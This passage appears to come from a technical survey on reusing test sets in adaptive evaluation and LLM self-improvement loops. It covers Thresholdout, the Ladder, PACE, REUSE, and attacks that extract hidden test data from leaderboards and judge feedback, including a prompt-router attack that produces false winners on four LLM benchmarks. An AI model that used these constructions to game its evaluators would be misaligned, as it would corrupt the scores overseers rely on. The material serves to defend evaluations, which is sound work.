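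In the proofs, an analyst knows the population but not which items are in the sample, and works out the sample from the evaluator's answers. The main tool comes from efforts to stop film piracy. A distributor gives each customer a copy with its own pattern of watermarks, designed so that even if several customers mix their copies, the pirated version identifies at least one of them. The items in the sample correspond to the pirates, and the evaluator's answers correspond to the pirated copy. The analyst encrypts each query so that the evaluator can read its values only on the items in the sample, so accurate answers must depend on those items and reveal them.

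After identifying one item, the analyst removes it from later queries and searches for the next. Hardt and Ullman's attack takes about n² queries to find each item, while Steinke and Ullman's takes about n² queries to find the whole sample. Once the analyst has found the whole sample, they can write a query whose average on the sample is far from its average in the population.

*Preserving Statistical Validity* shows that an evaluator can exceed these limits when computing time is unlimited and the number of possible items is not too large. The number of adaptive queries it can answer then grows exponentially with n. The method's running time grows with the number of possible items, which is 2^d for items described by d yes/no attributes. A question of 500 characters, at 7 bits per character, has d = 3,500, so no computer could run the method on ordinary text. The exception also disappears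 if d is of order n², because Steinke and Ullman's limit then applies even with unlimited computing time and without a cryptographic assumption.

Theorists have not settled how the limit depends on the tolerance. The known lower bound for k rounds at tolerance ε is about √k/ε items, while the method of adding noise to the answers needs about √k/ε². At ε = 0.05, the two differ by a factor of 20 in the number of items, or 400 in the number of rounds. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) calls closing this gap a central question in the field.

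The limit stays near n² even without the assumption, which may seem unrealistic, that the analyst knows the population and the evaluator doesn't. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that removes this advantage by having someone other than the analyst choose the population. The paper also describes a 2025 result on correlated items, where under natural conditions the limit drops to order n even for noisy answers. This could matter for test sets with several questions about one passage or many questions generated from one template.

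Cohen and colleagues prove that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any evaluator that uses no randomness, such as one that reports exact or rounded scores, into an error above 0.1 after about n log n queries. They produced the proof for the general case with ChatGPT (Astra 6).

In this attack, the analyst lists every sample the evaluator might hold and uses the evaluator's answers to rule samples out. Because the evaluator is deterministic, the analyst can compute how it would answer any query with each sample. The analyst looks for a query whose answer would vary enough across the samples that any accurate answer rules out at least a tenth of the list. To find one, the analyst starts with a query that is true of almost no items and makes it true of one more item at a time. The evaluator's answer must rise from near 0 to near 1, but each step can change the answer only for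 samples that contain the added item. At some point, therefore, a substantial share of the samples would produce a low answer and another substantial share a high one. Repeating this process reduces the list to one sample, and the analyst can then write a query whose answer on that sample misrepresents the population.

A small amount of randomness helps only a little. With b random bits, the evaluator can still fail after about n log n + b queries, so answering n² queries takes roughly n² random bits. This matters less in practice because real generators have limited computing power. Cohen and colleagues show that a deterministic evaluator can still answer about n² queries from such a generator by using part of its sample to seed a pseudorandom number generator, assuming secure pseudorandom number generators exist.

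### What worst-case bounds predict

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* uses simulated data to test how close an analyst can come to the worst-case bound, the most harm that a given amount of feedback could do. The data had 5,000 items, each a list of random plus and minus ones. The analyst used noisy answers to learn how each of k features correlated with one last feature, then asked a single query designed to combine these correlations as harmfully as possible. This is essentially the majority vote with noise added to the answers. Over 100 runs at each setting, the typical error was within a factor of 2.5 of the bound, even with 50,000 queries, so the bound for noisy answers is reasonably accurate for an adversary.

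The same number is much less informative for an ordinary generator. An error bound of 0.41 means that the transcript contained enough information for some procedure to produce an error of about that size. The score's actual error may be smaller, or zero. Exceeding the limits in the table is therefore a reason to check a score on fresh items, but not evidence of overfitting.

The bounds are more useful before a run than after it. They show, for example, that with 1,000 items, replacing exact scores with yes/no answers extends the guarantee by only one submission, from the first to the second. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold for dozens of rounds at this tolerance needs at least several thousand items.

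They also depend on a complete count of the feedback. If a team runs ten loops on the same questions and starts each from the best prompt of the last, the bits from all ten runs count towards the final score. Bits from earlier runs also count if a developer looks at the results between runs and changes the loop's instructions, even if the generator starts with an empty transcript.

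## Ways of answering that let a test set be reused

In most rounds of a feedback loop, the reused test set adds little information, because the revision is no better than the current version or its score is close to what the generator could have predicted from other data. Several mechanisms make a fixed set last longer by revealing little in those rounds and limiting the number of rounds in which they reveal more. These mechanisms control only the sampling gap, so a revision that exploits the judge's mistakes can still pass.

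### Checking a score against a second set

Thresholdout, a mechanism from Dwork and colleagues, needs two sets of items from the same source. The generator can study the first, the training set, in full. It can reach the second, the reused set, only through the mechanism. The developer chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. The generator then submits any rule that gives each item a value between 0 and 1, such as the marks a judge would give to a new prompt's answers. Thresholdout handles each submission as follows:

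1. It computes the average on the training set and the average on the reused set.
2. It compares the difference between them with T plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the reused-set average plus fresh noise and reduces B by one.
5. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

The generator can compute the training average itself, so the answer in step 3 gives it only one new bit of information, that the two sets roughly agree. Suppose T is 0.04 and a prompt averages 0.80 on the training set. If it averages 0.78 on the reused set, Thresholdout returns 0.80. If the prompt contains memorised training answers and averages only 0.71 on the reused set, Thresholdout returns something like 0.713 and the budget falls by one.

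The noise makes the mechanism differentially private, which is what protects later submissions. Suppose the generator makes m submissions. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population score until B submissions have overfitted the training set, provided the number of items n is at least of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The first factor is roughly the test set size that m submissions fixed in advance would require. The second is how much larger the test set must be to allow for submissions that overfit. Because m appears only inside logarithms, the number of submissions can be exponential in n, while the number that overfit can grow almost as fast as n².

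The theorem's constants make it impractical to use directly. For 100 submissions, a budget of five, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, its explicit conditions require about 28 million items. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the constants for direct application, and they used much less noise in their own experiment.

That experiment used 20,000 data points, half in each set. Each point had 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label of plus or minus one chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data. The analyst measured every attribute's correlation with the label on both sets and kept the attributes whose correlations had the same sign and were at least 0.01 in size on both. The classifier then took a majority vote over the 500 of these with the largest training correlations, much as the earlier example did with answer sheets.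 With ordinary reuse, it scored over 63% on both sets.

With Thresholdout (T = 0.04 and noise of about 0.01), the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the reused set. For a meaningless attribute, the correlations in the training set and the reused set typically differ by about 0.014, well below the threshold. Thresholdout therefore returned the training correlation almost every time, and the analyst couldn't find out which attributes happened to look predictive in the reused set. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 0.04, because Thresholdout ignores differences smaller than that.

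Dwork and colleagues also tested whether an analyst using Thresholdout could still find real patterns. They shifted 20 of the attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label, which made an accuracy of about 61% possible. The analyst still found a good classifier and again avoided overfitting.

### Limiting the failures or limiting the successes

Thresholdout's budget runs out quickly if the generator often overfits the training set. A language model that writes training answers into its prompt could use up the budget in a few rounds. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) raise this objection in *The Generic Holdout* for scientists who explore their data freely and so will make many bad proposals.

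Two simpler mechanisms add no noise and return only yes or no. In SparseValidate, also from Dwork and colleagues, the generator can submit any test for the evaluator to run on the whole reused set. The test might be whether a prompt's average is more than 0.05 below its training average, or whether a clustering method finds different groups in the training and reused sets. A "yes" signals a problem. The evaluator stops after m tests or B "yes" answers, whichever comes first.

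The guarantee uses the same count of transcripts as before, about 79 million for the hundredth test with a budget of five. Multiplying by that count turns a one-in-ten-billion chance of a false alarm on fresh data into at most a 1-in-126 chance in the loop. Such small probabilities are realistic, because with 10,000 questions Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that an average is off by 0.035 or more below one in ten billion.

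Unlike Thresholdout, SparseValidate can handle tests that aren't averages. But the number of failures it can tolerate grows only in proportion to n, compared with almost n² for Thresholdout, and it doesn't supply a corrected score when a check fails.

The Generic Holdout limits successes instead. The generator proposes a claim, such as "this prompt beats the current one", and the evaluator returns pass or fail. The procedure ends after k passes or s tests. If a false claim would pass a fresh test with probability at most p, the chance that any false claim passes during the whole procedure is at most

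s^k × p

If a procedure allows 100 tests and stops at the first pass, keeping the total risk at 5% requires p = 0.0005, the same as the usual correction for 100 claims fixed in advance. If it continues until the third pass, p must be 0.00000005. The number of items needed typically grows in proportion to k log s, where k is the number of passes allowed and s is the number of tests, so allowing an extra pass requires many more additional items than allowing an extra failure.

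Nakkiran and Błasiok use a thought experiment to explain why reporting failures does so little to erode a test set's value. Before testing anything, a scientist could write down a first claim, pretend that it had failed, write down the next claim, and so on. This list would include every claim that the real procedure tests up to its first success, and the scientist could write it without access to the reused set. Feedback that consists only of failures therefore does no more harm than testing a long list of candidates fixed in advance. This stops being true if the evaluator also reports how close each claim came to passing, because the generator can then combine the near misses as the majority vote does.

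### Showing a score only after a clear gain

A developer who wants to follow progress needs more than pass or fail. The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt, keeps one displayed score and a step size η. For each new submission, the Ladder computes the average score on the reused set. If that average beats the displayed score by more than η, the Ladder displays the new average, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

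Here is a run on 1,000 questions with η = 0.02:

| Round | Average on the reused set | Average needed | Displayed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | Any | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.757 | Above 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.766 | Above 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.779 | Above 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.771 | Above 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.793 | Above 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.815 | Above 0.82 | 0.80 |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown six record scores in these seven rounds, but the Ladder shows three. Round 2 got 13 more answers right than round 1, but the generator can't tell whether it did better or worse. Rounding can also hide an improvement larger than the step size. Round 7 beats round 6 by 0.022, but round 6 had rounded up to 0.80, so the Ladder doesn't show round 7 as a record.

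The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is how the Ladder avoids the hardness results for answering every query accurately. After t rounds,

P(|best population score so far − displayed score| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1)

The term with 1/η comes from the count of transcripts, since the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times between 0 and 1.

With 10,000 questions, η = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the Ladder's total error bound is about 0.15 after 50 rounds. A counting argument gives the same bound for 50 exact scores, so the Ladder's guarantee is no better over 50 rounds. After 5,000 rounds, the Ladder's bound is only 0.17, while the bound for exact scores exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

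The developer has to choose η. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that if η is too large, participants cluster at the same few scores and learn little from the leaderboard. If it is too small, the leaderboard reveals enough for participants to overfit. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the best one item by item and requires a gain of at least one standard error of the difference. If two prompts get different marks on only 60 of 1,000 questions, the required gain is about 0.008, or eight questions. There is no proof that this version works, since the standard error assumes that the submission doesn't depend on the questions.

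Blum and Hardt tested the automatic version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The rankings barely changed, with only a few neighbouring entries in the top ten trading places. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest leaderboard, but the test couldn't show whether it prevents overfitting because little had occurred in that competition. They tested that separately with the boosting attack, which they adapted to combine only the sheets that set a new record. The Ladder's error was no larger than the error from picking the best of the random sheets.

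With the best choice of η, the Ladder's error shrinks as n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms, so halving the error takes eight times as many items. An ordinary first test needs only four times as many. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrows the gap by adding noise to both the comparison and the displayed score. The error of this Shaky Ladder shrinks as n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many items. Hardt also proves that no mechanism's error can shrink faster than n^(−1/3) if the scores it releases are always close to the exact averages, so the noise is necessary for the faster rate.

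A leaderboard whose error shrank faster than n^(−2/5) would also answer a modest number of general adaptive queries more accurately than any known method. To find the average of any query, an analyst can submit half the query's value plus an offset, and raise the offset in small steps until the leaderboard shows a new best score. Subtracting the offset from that score and doubling the result gives the average.

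### Accepting one revision at a time

Self-improving agents rewrite their own prompts, tools or code and keep the versions that score higher. Their developers mainly need to know whether to keep a revision, so recent work applies statistical tests to that decision.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each decision about whether to accept a revised agent as a series of bets. The evaluator runs the current and revised agents on the same questions, one at a time, and ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, which it multiplies by 1.5 when only the revised agent is right and by 0.5 when only the current agent is right. It accepts the revision if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

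If the revision is no better, the bets are fair at best. Ville's inequality, a result about fair games, then gives at most a 5% chance that the stake will ever reach 20. The evaluator can check after every question and stop early without raising the risk of wrongly accepting the revision above 5%. Eight wins in a row are enough for acceptance, but a revision that also loses three times needs 13 wins.

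The 5% limit applies to each revision separately, not to a whole run. If an agent proposes 100 worthless revisions, the evaluator could accept five of them on average and still meet the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the revision doesn't depend on the questions that test it. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and treats the effect of reusing the questions as an empirical matter.

In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models revised their own prompts. Revisions were scored on the same 40 questions and audited on 120 others. In one setting, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. A simple rule that kept any revision with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false according to the audit. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. PACE accepted at most 0.3 revisions per run, and accuracy stayed within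 about a point of where it started. In another setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, and PACE accepted only its removal. When the instruction did less damage, PACE gained 0.14 in accuracy while the simple rule gained 0.18, because weak evidence doesn't always bring the stake to 20.

### One error budget for a whole run

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, which extends the guarantee to every acceptance in a run. In each round, the generator submits K candidates. The evaluator compares each with the current system on all n items and applies a sign test to the items on which they differ. The test calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce at least as many wins for the candidate. If several candidates pass, the evaluator promotes the one with the largest measured gain. It reports to the generator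 only which candidate it promoted, if any.

The guarantee needs two assumptions:

1. The reused set is independent of the starting system, the development data and the generator's own randomness.
2. The reused set influences the candidates only through earlier promotion decisions.

The first assumption fails if the benchmark was in a language model's training data. The second fails if a developer looks at the scores and adjusts the generator partway through.

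Under these assumptions, a history of decisions fixes the current system and the next candidates without any further use of the reused set. Before round t, with p promotions so far, the promotions could have fallen in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. REUSE divides its total error allowance α over all these histories and over the K new candidates, so each comparison gets

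δ = α × w_t × v_p / (C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1))

where w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). These weights each add up to at most 1, so the errors over all possible comparisons add up to at most α. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is therefore a real improvement in population score.

REUSE uses half of each δ for the sign test and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The evaluator adds this bound to a running total but does not show the bound to the generator. The table shows how strict the sign test becomes with α = 0.05, for a candidate that differs from the current system on 100 of 2,000 items.

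| Situation | Wins needed out of 100 | Measured gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, eight candidates | 67 | 1.7 points |
| Round 50, eight candidates, no promotions yet | 75 | 2.5 points |
| Round 50, eight candidates, three earlier promotions | 88 | 3.8 points |
| Fourth test, one candidate, three earlier promotions | 70 | 2.0 points |

As in the Generic Holdout, each success erodes the test set's value much more than a long run of failures does. The last row shows that the developer can reduce this erosion by choosing one candidate using development data and testing only that one on the reused set. K then becomes 1, and rounds without a test don't count towards t.

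Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct a generator that adds a meaningless variation to each small, real improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the variation happens to raise its score on the reused set. Each promotion therefore reveals a variation that raises the score. After enough promotions, the generator combines these variations into a candidate with no real gain, like the last sheet in the majority vote. For a broad class of threshold tests, they show that this candidate will almost certainly pass unless the required evidence grows with the number of promotions roughly as fast as it does in REUSE. The construction relies on scores that aren't simply right or wrong, so it doesn't settle the question for every pass/fail test.

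### What false promotions cost in practice

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on the Covertype dataset, where the task was to decide whether a patch of land had one particular type of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning pipeline, each affecting at most two settings. They ran each method 30 times with a reused set of 2,000 items and 30 times with one of 10,000. They measured true improvement on 50,000 other items and called a promotion false if the gain there was zero or negative.

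The simplest alternative to PACE, best-of-K, promoted the candidate with the largest positive gain on the reused test set. Another applied a 5% significance test to every candidate, to represent PACE without its betting procedure. A third, Bonferroni, divided the 5% significance level equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons.

| Method | Items | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True final gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
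|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 2,000 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| 5% test per candidate | 2,000 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni | 2,000 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |
| Best-of-K | 10,000 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 | 0.15 |
| 5% test per candidate | 10,000 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 | 0.06 |

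With 2,000 items, nearly a fifth of best-of-K's promotions were false, yet its final systems were as good on average as those from REUSE. Even the worst false promotion lowered performance by only 0.89 points, and the search had many rounds left to find real gains. The clearer harm was to the reported result, which best-of-K overstated by 0.43 points. The harm was much greater for ZayxShawn's smallest model, but there were only 40 questions and no large improvement to find. These results suggest that false promotions matter most when real improvements are scarce and the reused set is small.

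The comparison also gave REUSE an advantage unrelated to its error budget. REUSE screened candidates on 20,000 development examples before testing any on the reused set, and in ten additional runs it used the reused set only about four times per run. The rival methods made every promotion decision on the reused set, and their generators received the scores. When Sun and colleagues had REUSE test one candidate in every round, it still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 items it averaged only one promotion per run.

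The averages also don't show the difference in typical results. The median gain was about 6.9 points for REUSE and 7.2 for best-of-K. Four of the 30 REUSE runs with 2,000 items ended with gains of about 10 points or more, while no best-of-K run exceeded 7.4.

Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of the final test in a smaller experiment. They cut the development set to 500 examples and loosened the screening so that more bad candidates got through. In ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that offered no real gain. A version that skipped the test and promoted everything made six false promotions. The two versions' final systems did not differ significantly in quality.

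The guarantee also gives much less information about the size of a gain than about its direction. In the ten additional runs with 2,000 items, the true gain averaged 6.38 points, but the running total that REUSE could certify averaged only 0.74. A developer who wants to report the size of the improvement would do better to keep a separate set for that purpose.

### What the generator no longer learns

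Each mechanism protects the reused set by withholding something that could have helped the next revision.

| Mechanism | Feedback from the reused set | What it withholds | What uses up the allowance fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout | Agreement with the training average, or a noisy score | Small differences between the two sets | Overfitting the training set |
| SparseValidate | Yes or no | The correct score after a failed check | Failed checks |
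| Generic Holdout | Pass or fail | How close a claim came to passing | Confirmed claims |
| Ladder | A rounded score after a clear gain | Small gains and all losses | New best scores |
| REUSE | Which candidate won, if any | All scores, and the size of the gain | Promotions |

PACE is not in the table because its guarantee concerns the acceptance test and doesn't depend on limiting the feedback over a run.

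The lost detail matters most for near misses. Under the Generic Holdout, the Ladder or REUSE, a revision that falls one question short gets the same response as one that ruins the prompt. A generator that relied on this feedback alone would have little to guide its search. Thresholdout, the Generic Holdout and REUSE avoid this by giving the generator a second set, where it can read every question, see which answers failed and try again without limit. The reused set is then needed only to check whether the improvement carries over.

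This arrangement needs enough items for two sets, and the development set has to be good enough to guide the search. It also rules out the most useful feedback a language model judge can give about the reused set, which is an explanation of why an answer failed. That explanation would reach the generator outside the promotion decision, which would break REUSE's second assumption. Sun and colleagues suggest that future versions could allow rounded scores or other richer signals, provided the error budget counts the information they carry.

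## What changes when feedback covers several criteria or includes written criticism

LLM judges often return more than one number. A judge might mark each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance and style, then write a paragraph about what went wrong. The extra detail helps the generator but uses up a test set much faster. With 10,000 questions and a tolerance of 0.05, the counting formula gives an allowance of 66 bits of feedback. One average on a five-point scale takes about 15 bits, so the allowance lasts four rounds. Five such averages take 76 bits, so the first round exceeds the allowance.

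With a single score, the Ladder avoids most of this problem by reporting a score only when it clearly beats the previous best. A natural extension to several criteria is to report a submission only if it is the best at something. Allouah and Duchi show that this protects much less well, because a great many submissions can meet that condition.

### How many submissions can take the lead

The leaderboard has d criteria, each an average loss between 0 and 1. In every round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses criterion weights that add up to 1. The leaderboard reports only the lowest weighted loss among all models submitted so far. If the weights never change, this is an ordinary single-score leaderboard, and the lowest loss can fall by 0.1 at most ten times.

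If the weights can change, a model can take the lead without beating earlier models on the old weights. Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria:

| Submission | Loss on criterion 1 | Loss on criterion 2 | Weights that put it ahead | Its weighted loss | Best earlier weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Any | – | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | ½ and ½ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

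Submissions 2 and 3 each beat every earlier submission by at least 0.1 under some choice of weights. *Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest possible sequence of this kind, for a given margin and set of allowed weights.

If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows slowly with the number of criteria. With five criteria and a margin of 0.1, it is 51. If users can mix the criteria in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi construct a sequence of 4,096 submissions that take the lead one after another, each by at least 1/48.

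### How each new leader reveals an answer

Suppose an analyst wants to know the average μ of some quantity between −1 and 1. The analyst can hide this question in a submission that is certain to take the lead. For submission 2 in the table, the construction replaces the loss of 0.4 on both criteria with

0.95 × 0.4 + 0.025 × (1 + μ) = 0.405 + 0.025μ

For any value of μ, the adjusted loss of submission 2 lies between 0.38 and 0.43. Submission 1, adjusted in the same way, can't get below 0.475 under equal weights, so the leaderboard must report the loss of submission 2. If it reports 0.41, the analyst learns that μ is about 0.2. An error of 0.001 in the reported loss becomes an error of 0.04 in μ.

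The analyst can then use this answer to choose a new question and attach it to the next submission. A leaderboard that reports only the best score so far therefore answers one adaptive query per round until it reaches the frontier capacity. It needs as many items as any other evaluator that answers that many queries accurately.

Naming the winner without its score doesn't prevent this. The analyst submits two models with the same underlying losses, one including the unknown μ and the other a known constant. The winner shows whether μ is smaller than the constant, to within the leaderboard's tolerance. A few more comparisons narrow down μ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Each estimate of μ takes several pairs of submissions, but at a fixed accuracy that number doesn't grow with the length of the run.

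### From log k to the square root of k

Allouah and Duchi work out how large a test set must be to keep the leaderboard accurate over k submissions, whatever weights the users choose. For a small fixed error and a small fixed chance of failure, the required number of items grows like

- log k, if the number of criteria is fixed
- √k, if the number of criteria is at least some constant times log k

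The first rate is the same as for submissions written in advance. The second is the rate for general adaptive queries, where n items support about n² rounds. Between these two rates, the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches √k. This requirement holds even if users fix all their weights before the run and the leaderboard reveals only the winner. It also applies to leaderboards that publish every criterion's score, since anyone can calculate the weighted results from those scores.

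Squaring the number of submissions, k, only doubles the number of criteria needed to reach the second rate, because that number is proportional to log k. But the theorem doesn't supply a usable value for the constant, so a developer can't use it to determine whether five criteria are already too many.

The *Frontier Ladder* is their mechanism for keeping the cost down when there are few criteria. It can't judge a submission by the current user's weights alone. If the first model has losses of 0 and 1 and the second has losses of 1 and 0, the second looks worthless to a user who cares only about criterion 1, but a later user who cares only about criterion 2 will want it. The Frontier Ladder therefore handles each submission as follows:

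1. It computes the average loss on every criterion.
2. It finds the weights under which the submission would improve most on the models it has kept.
3. It adds noise to that improvement and compares it with a threshold.
4. If the improvement passes, it keeps a noisy copy of the submission's losses.
5. It reports the best kept result under the current user's weights.

Frontier capacity limits how often step 4 can happen, much as the step size limits the number of records in the original Ladder. But with two criteria and a tolerance of 0.05, the general bound allows about 640,000 kept submissions, so it does not restrict a run of ordinary length. In that case, adding noise to every answer, as in general adaptive analysis, works about as well. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler mechanism could preserve useful comparisons with test sets of realistic size.

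### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

They also attacked saved results from four benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. For each benchmark, they chose two strong models that tended to fail on different questions. They submitted thousands of random "prompt routers", each a fixed rule that sends some questions to one model and the rest to the other. These routers take the place of the random answer sheets in the earlier majority vote.

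With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record, and kept the routers that did. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. Of the routers whose scores it saw, it kept those with an overall score above the midpoint between the two models' overall scores. In both cases, the last submission sent each question to the model that most of the kept routers would have chosen.

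The budget was 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials on each benchmark, dividing the questions at random into a reused set and a held-out set. They counted a false winner whenever the last router ranked first against the genuine models on the reused set but not on the held-out set. The score gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published score and the best held-out score, and the table gives its 90th percentile over the trials, in percentage points.

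| Benchmark | Criteria | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score | Score gap, multi-criteria | Score gap, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.36 | 3.86 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.54 | 7.22 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.62 | 2.00 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.93 | 3.48 |
| Mean | | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.36 | 4.14 |

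The last router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. The difference between the two kinds of feedback comes from how many routers they revealed. On HELM Capabilities, an average run revealed about 1,018 routers with multi-criteria feedback and two with single-score feedback.

The multi-criteria attack could begin only if the leaderboard had revealed the scores of both underlying models. On every benchmark, the share of trials in which this happened matches the false-winner rate, so the attack seems to have succeeded whenever it could start. Ordinary sampling error also contributes to the score gap. On HELM Lite, the single-score leaderboard revealed almost no routers, so sampling error must account for most of its 2-point gap.

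Requiring a larger improvement before declaring a winner reduces false winners. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and 8.4% with single-score feedback. However, much larger margins also rule out real improvements.

Few developers submit thousands of random routers. Allouah and Duchi say the attack shows that a vulnerability exists, but not how often ordinary development encounters it. Still, the attack weakens one reason for optimism, which is that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder. A developer who keeps one prompt because it is the clearest and another because it is the most accurate is responding to records on more than one criterion.

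Some prompt optimisers use far more than ten criteria. *GEPA* (2025), a method in which a language model rewrites prompts after reading records of their failures, tracks the best score on each item and favours candidates that lead on many of them, so each item is in effect its own criterion. The theorem covers averages over many items, so it doesn't show how much this erodes the evaluator's value as a check, but a candidate can clearly survive by being lucky on a few items.

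### Counting the bits in a written criticism

Written criticism can carry far more information than a set of scores. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) put the maximum at about 17 bits per token (a word or part of a word), assuming every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A criticism of 150 words is about 200 tokens, so it can carry at most about 3,300 bits.

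Real text is much more predictable than that. Using a language model to predict each token, Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat text to 18% of the ceiling on average, and to 9% after adapting the model to the topic. At 18%, the criticism takes about 600 bits. *LLMZip* (2023) estimates 0.71 to 0.85 bits per character for English text, which gives a similar total of 640 to 770 bits for 900 characters.

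The table shows the counting formula's error bound for the score that follows six rounds of feedback, with a 5% chance that the bound fails. A bound above 1 provides no guarantee.

| Feedback in each round | Error bound, 1,000 questions | Error bound, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Better or not | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One average on a five-point scale | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Five averages on a five-point scale | 0.36 | 0.13 |
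| Which questions the revision fixed or broke | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| A 150-word criticism, at 600 bits | Above 1 | 0.35 |
| A 150-word criticism, at 17 bits per token | Above 1 | 0.83 |

With 1,000 questions, the bound becomes useless in the fifth round at 600 bits per criticism, and in the first round at 17 bits per token. With 10,000 questions, it lasts about 48 rounds at 600 bits per criticism and about eight at 17 bits per token, although it is too loose to be of much use long before then.

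The bound gives no guarantee once the judge has returned about 2.9 bits per question. A larger test set therefore doesn't help if the judge comments on every question, because the feedback grows with the set. Lists of per-task results have the same problem. In *VERSE*, a method for improving the prompts and tools around an AI agent, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) count up to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, per task, because a revision may have fixed the task, broken it or left it unchanged. Two complete lists can therefore return up to 3.17 bits per task, which is enough to exceed the 2.9-bit limit for a test set of any size.

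The 600-bit row also requires refining the formula to give more likely criticisms a larger share of the error allowance. The shares would be based on a language model's probabilities, fixed before anyone draws the questions. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest this for short descriptions of machine-learning strategies, but say that how to build a suitable model is still an open question.

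### Why a long criticism may reveal little

The count measures how many different things the judge could have written, but overfitting depends on how much the criticism would have changed with different test questions. That change may be very small.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) handles this with a hypothetical referee who knows everything known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since. The length of a description is the number of bits this referee would need to reproduce a result, so standard knowledge adds nothing to the length. Wang and colleagues' bound on average overstatement similarly counts only the uncertainty about the feedback that remains once the training data and the optimiser's own random choices are known.

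Neither paper tests this idea on a judge's written feedback, so applying it there is an inference from their definitions. Suppose the judge writes a paragraph saying that many answers give a number without its units. If the model forgets units on almost any set of questions, the judge would have written much the same about a different 1,000 questions, and a developer who had tried the prompt on training questions could have predicted most of it. The exact wording may vary at random, which adds bits to the count but reveals nothing about the test set. Now suppose the judge writes instead that the answer to question 412 is 1,847. This feedback is much shorter, but a generator can copy the answer into the prompt and gain a mark on that question without doing any better on new ones.

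A criticism can also contain knowledge that the generator lacked. A correct explanation of a statistical test, for example, should help with any question that uses the test. If the score rises for this reason, the rise is not overfitting, however many bits of information the explanation contained. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) shows that in certain environments learning from written feedback can be exponentially more efficient than learning from rewards alone.

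Useful advice doesn't need many bits. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, ask the larger Claude Opus ten yes/no questions about its attempt at a problem and then revise the attempt. On school mathematics problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, this corrected 23% of the answers. When Haiku answered its own questions, it still corrected 19%, so most of the benefit came from Haiku rechecking its own work.

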